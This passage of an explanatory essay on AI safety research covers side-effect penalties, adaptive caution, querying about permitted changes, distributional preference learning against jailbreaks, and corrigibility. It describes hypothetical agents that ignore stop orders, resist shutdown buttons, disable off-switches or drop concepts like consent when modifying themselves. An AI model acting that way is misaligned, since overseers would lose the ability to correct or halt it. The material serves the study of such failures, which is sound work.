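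The bonus alone would encourage the agent to interfere. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a diner. Once the diner has eaten it, no future task can involve the sushi, so the agent has a reason to take the dish away. They therefore compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. If the imaginary agent would need n′ steps for a task, the real one gets γ raised to the larger of n and n′. The imaginary agent can never reach the sushi after the diner has eaten it, so n′ is infinite and the real agent gains nothing by taking the dish.

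They compared the method with a simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state. The simpler bonus kept the agent from breaking a vase, but it failed when the task required an irreversible action, because the agent then lost the bonus and had no more reason to avoid side effects. With the bonus calculated exactly, the future-task agent caused no side effects and never interfered with the sushi, but the calculation ran out of memory in the largest world. When a small neural network approximated the bonus, the agent caused 0.12 to 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 1 to 3 without a bonus.

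### Setting λ from observed harm

All these penalties leave the designer to choose λ. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent works. Several overseers, which can be small language models or simple rules, score each action that the agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and their scores for a conservative baseline action, such as handing the decision to a person. After each step the agent observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and sets

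new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the rate of harm that the user will accept and η is the size of the adjustment.

Suppose α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, and the coffee robot starts at λ = 1, where it prefers plan A. Each harmless trip lowers λ by 0.005. After about 50 such trips, λ drops below 0.75 and the robot switches to plan B. If B does harm, λ rises by 0.095 and the robot returns to A for a while. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss stays at or below α for any sequence of situations, as long as a high enough λ eliminates harmful actions.

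In tests on software tasks, weak overseers restrained a stronger agent that was trying to do harm. In a set of text-based games, the method substantially reduced unethical actions while preserving the agent's score. In both settings, the rates of harm came close to the targets.

Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's revised lists, the update works only if someone or something recognises a loss when it happens. An unnoticed loss lowers λ, just as a harmless trip does. The guarantee also applies only to an average, in which each loss counts for at most 1, so it can't rule out a single early disaster.

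### Asking which side effects are allowed

A robot can avoid guessing λ by refusing to cause any change that it doesn't know to be acceptable. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into three groups. The robot may change free features, such as its own position, must not change locked ones, and doesn't know whether it may change the rest. It treats these unknown features as locked until the person says otherwise. This is equivalent to a residual in which λ is zero for free features and infinite for all others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee depends on similar restraint, since it applies to a robot that holds unlisted attributes constant.

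This can make the robot very inefficient, so it works out which answers could matter and then asks questions. In the main example, a robot has to reach a switch in an office with a carpet, three boxes and several doors. One box and one door are irrelevant, because no best route would disturb them whatever the person allowed. Four unknown features remain, and the robot asks about the ones whose answers best protect it against regret.

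Suppose the known safe route across a desk is worth 4, a route over a notebook is worth 8 and a route that brushes a plant is worth 7. The robot may ask about one object. If it asks about the notebook and the answer is no, it gets 4, but asking about the plant might have got it 7, so its regret is at most 3. If it asks about the plant and the answer is no, it also gets 4, but asking about the notebook might have got it 8, so its regret could be 4. It therefore asks about the notebook, which keeps its maximum regret lower.

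In 1,500 simulated layouts with ten carpets each, the algorithm found the same questions as an exhaustive search in much less time. A simpler method that chose features greedily often did as well when the robot could ask about only a few features, but did worse when there were many relevant features to choose from.

Sometimes every route changes something the robot might not be allowed to change, so it has no plan that is known to be safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same researchers, has the robot ask as few questions as possible, on average, to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

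### Disagreement as a trace of what is missing

Language model developers usually combine comparisons from many people without recording why each person preferred an answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model hidden context, such as the person's identity, the instructions they followed or the day of the week. An answer a has utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, but the model has to assign one score to a for all values of z.

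In their example, a chatbot advises students about college, and most of its users come from well-off families. Suppose that information about grants for poorer students has a utility of −1 for the 80% of users who find it slightly annoying, and 20 for the other 20%. Its average utility is 3.2, but 80% of comparisons favour the answer without it, so ordinary preference learning scores that answer higher.

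Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats another. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons alone. For example, if the poorer students gained 2 instead of 20, the average would be −0.4, but every comparison would come out the same.

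Their remedy is to learn a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. This spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as comparisons accumulate. At the level of a whole dataset, they measure

r² = variance of μ across answers / (that variance + average σ²)

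A low r² suggests that something missing from the model's inputs affects the feedback.

They tested this on comparisons in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two together. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave a lower r² for the combined data, but 0.53 was the combined result in the first and the harmlessness result in the second. An r² is therefore hard to interpret without others from the same version to compare it with, and ordinary carelessness by raters also lowers it.

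The distribution also allows cautious scoring. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer at the level that its utility exceeds with 99% probability, which for a normal distribution is μ − 2.33σ. This is the worst-case objective once more, with a penalty learned from disagreement in place of λd. They applied it to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer:

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
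|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Second version, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Second version, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the learned distribution cautiously; learning it was not enough by itself. The method also works only when hidden context makes people disagree. If every rater overlooks the same factual error, their comparisons agree and σ stays small. The ten mornings on which the person always went around the laptop would likewise show no disagreement.

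### The distance needs a list of its own

One objection is that this approach only replaces one specification problem with another. The robot no longer needs a list of everything people value, but it needs a distance d, and someone has to decide what counts as a change. Krakovna and colleagues compare this to the frame problem of early AI research, the difficulty of specifying everything an action leaves unchanged.

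A higher λ does not help with side effects that d omits. Suppose d counts only objects that the robot knocks over. A spill that ruins the laptop without moving it then has a distance of zero, so the penalty is zero for every λ. The other methods have the same weakness. An auxiliary reward protects the laptop only if it depends on the laptop's state. Overman and Bayati's penalty is zero for any action that all the overseers score exactly the same as the baseline. The robot that asks about side effects won't ask about something absent from its description of the office.

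A defender can reply that the list behind d is much easier to write. The designer doesn't need to know whether people like a change, how much they care or what to call it. Random auxiliary rewards and the 50 raw measurements in the lava tests both worked without this information. A robot with a camera could in principle count every visible change.

But counting everything makes the robot too cautious. Suppose it tracks 1,000 trivial measurements, such as the temperature of the air above each patch of the desk, and plan A changes each by 0.01. The plan's distance rises from 2 to 12, and its worst case at λ = 1 falls from 3 to −7, so the robot does nothing. Dividing by the number of measurements would solve this, but the laptop would then count for only a thousandth of the total. The designer has to decide which measurements deserve more weight, and that is partly a judgement about what people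 value. The grid worlds hardly tested this problem, because they had few states and nothing irrelevant in them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn from human feedback which future tasks are likely. This would deliberately reintroduce information about values.

The choice of default raises a similar difficulty. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would destroy it. If the agent compares the present with a world in which it never acted, the intact vase counts as a change, so it puts the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step. This can fail too, as in an example where an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, the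 broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues, who give this example, recommend comparing with a world in which the agent never acted, the default that Turner and colleagues reject. People would want the vase intact in both cases, but neither rule for choosing the default includes that information.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

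A second objection is that an uncertain robot has a reason to let a person stop or correct it, but this reason weakens as the robot learns more. Suppose the robot gives plan B an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead without asking is worth 4.4 on average. Letting the person stop the robot if the plan is bad is worth 6.4, so deferring gains 2. The gain falls to 0.1 when the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, and to zero when it is certain.

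Researchers at Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this objection to the work on assistance games by Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, and called it the problem of fully updated deference. If the robot's model contains the truth, the problem does little harm, because a robot that has learned everything knows what the person wants. The danger is a robot that has learned everything its model allows and is still wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

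*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a small example. A parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a cautious one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the agent value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. That is more than 1 for either value of θ, so the faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person orders and however much it learns about θ. When θ = 1, the result is −50. This happens 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the expected value is negative.

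Adding a shutdown button does not help, because the faulty agent expects a worse result if it obeys. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can get an average of 0.9, but this fails if the agent can avoid the place where the button works. Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't help either, since a large enough reward makes a correctly programmed agent shut down too. Carey concludes that agents of this kind would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is not feasible to compute. He argues for shutdown mechanisms that need only one small, verified part of the program to be correct.

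A missing feature can have the same effect as the sign error. If a plan scores well under every reward on the robot's list, the robot has no reason to stop, however uncertain it is about which reward is correct.

Persistent uncertainty isn't always useful either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a limit on how much an IRL learner can infer from an action that suits two goals. Suppose a robot thinks a person is equally likely to want only tea or to be equally happy with tea or coffee. Someone who wants only tea always asks for it, while someone who is happy with either asks for tea half the time. After one request for tea, the robot's belief that the person wants only tea rises only to two thirds, even if the person never makes a mistake. The paper treats this as a limitation of IRL, since the robot still has to act without knowing the goal.

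### What a permanent residual would change

A residual with a fixed λ never shrinks as the robot learns about w, so the robot always has something left to be cautious about. This does not answer the objection, because the worst-case rule selects a plan only if it beats doing nothing under every residual that the robot considers possible. At λ = 0.5, plan B is worth at least 5. If the person then says "stop", the robot's model implies that the person is making a mistake, which puts the robot in the same position as Carey's faulty agent.

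A larger λ makes this less likely, but it can also stop the robot from doing useful work. Carey's faulty agent values the risky action at 54. If that action had a distance of 6, λ would have to reach 9 before the agent preferred shutting down. At λ = 9, plan A has a worst case of −13, and the robot would never bring coffee.

The penalty on disabling an off-switch, by contrast, comes from the change in what the agent could achieve, so it doesn't fade as the agent learns what the person wants. Turner and colleagues point out that it also doesn't require a correct model of human rewards. But the penalty only works if it exceeds whatever the agent mistakenly expects to gain, and if d registers every way of avoiding shutdown.

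A designer could also let the robot treat an order to stop as evidence that its λ is too low. A person who stops plan B must expect a residual below −8, which at a distance of 6 means that λ is above 1.33. The robot would raise λ past that value and switch to plan A. If the person stopped A as well, λ would have to be above 2.5, and the robot would stand still. This robot would obey every order to stop if its λ had no upper limit, but a single careless "stop" could make it useless until someone lowered λ again.

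The residual also has to persist when a system modifies itself. According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), an agent that can revise its own hypothesis space may discard concepts such as consent or harm because they seem redundant for earning reward. The agent would then treat corrections about those concepts as noise or isolated exceptions. The paper derives this argument from its theoretical framework and illustrates it with some empirical results, but does not yet claim to have validated it in deployed systems. A residual term that only ever lowers an agent's score would be an obvious candidate for removal.

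A permanent residual makes the robot less useful by an amount that depends on how often the worst case is real. At λ = 3 the robot refuses plan B, which brings 8 if the residual is zero and −10 in the worst case. If these are the only two possibilities, refusing is better on average only when the worst case has a probability above 44%. Such caution makes sense when the loss is irreversible or more than the person can bear. It is excessive when the possible harm is a splashed notepad, because the robot gives up a lot of coffee to avoid minor damage.

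Letting λ fall after harmless trips, as Overman and Bayati do, recovers much of this loss, but the robot then becomes less cautious during a quiet period. Another way to reduce the loss is for the person to give permission. If the person says that four of the six objects in plan B's way don't matter, the plan's distance falls to 2 and its worst case at λ = 3 rises from −10 to 2, so the robot can go ahead. Putting those four objects in a drawer would have the same effect, an approach that *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* calls environment shaping. The robot stays as cautious as before about everything the person hasn't mentioned. However, permission can go out of date. A robot allowed to splash the pile of old papers will still do so after someone leaves a signed contract on top.
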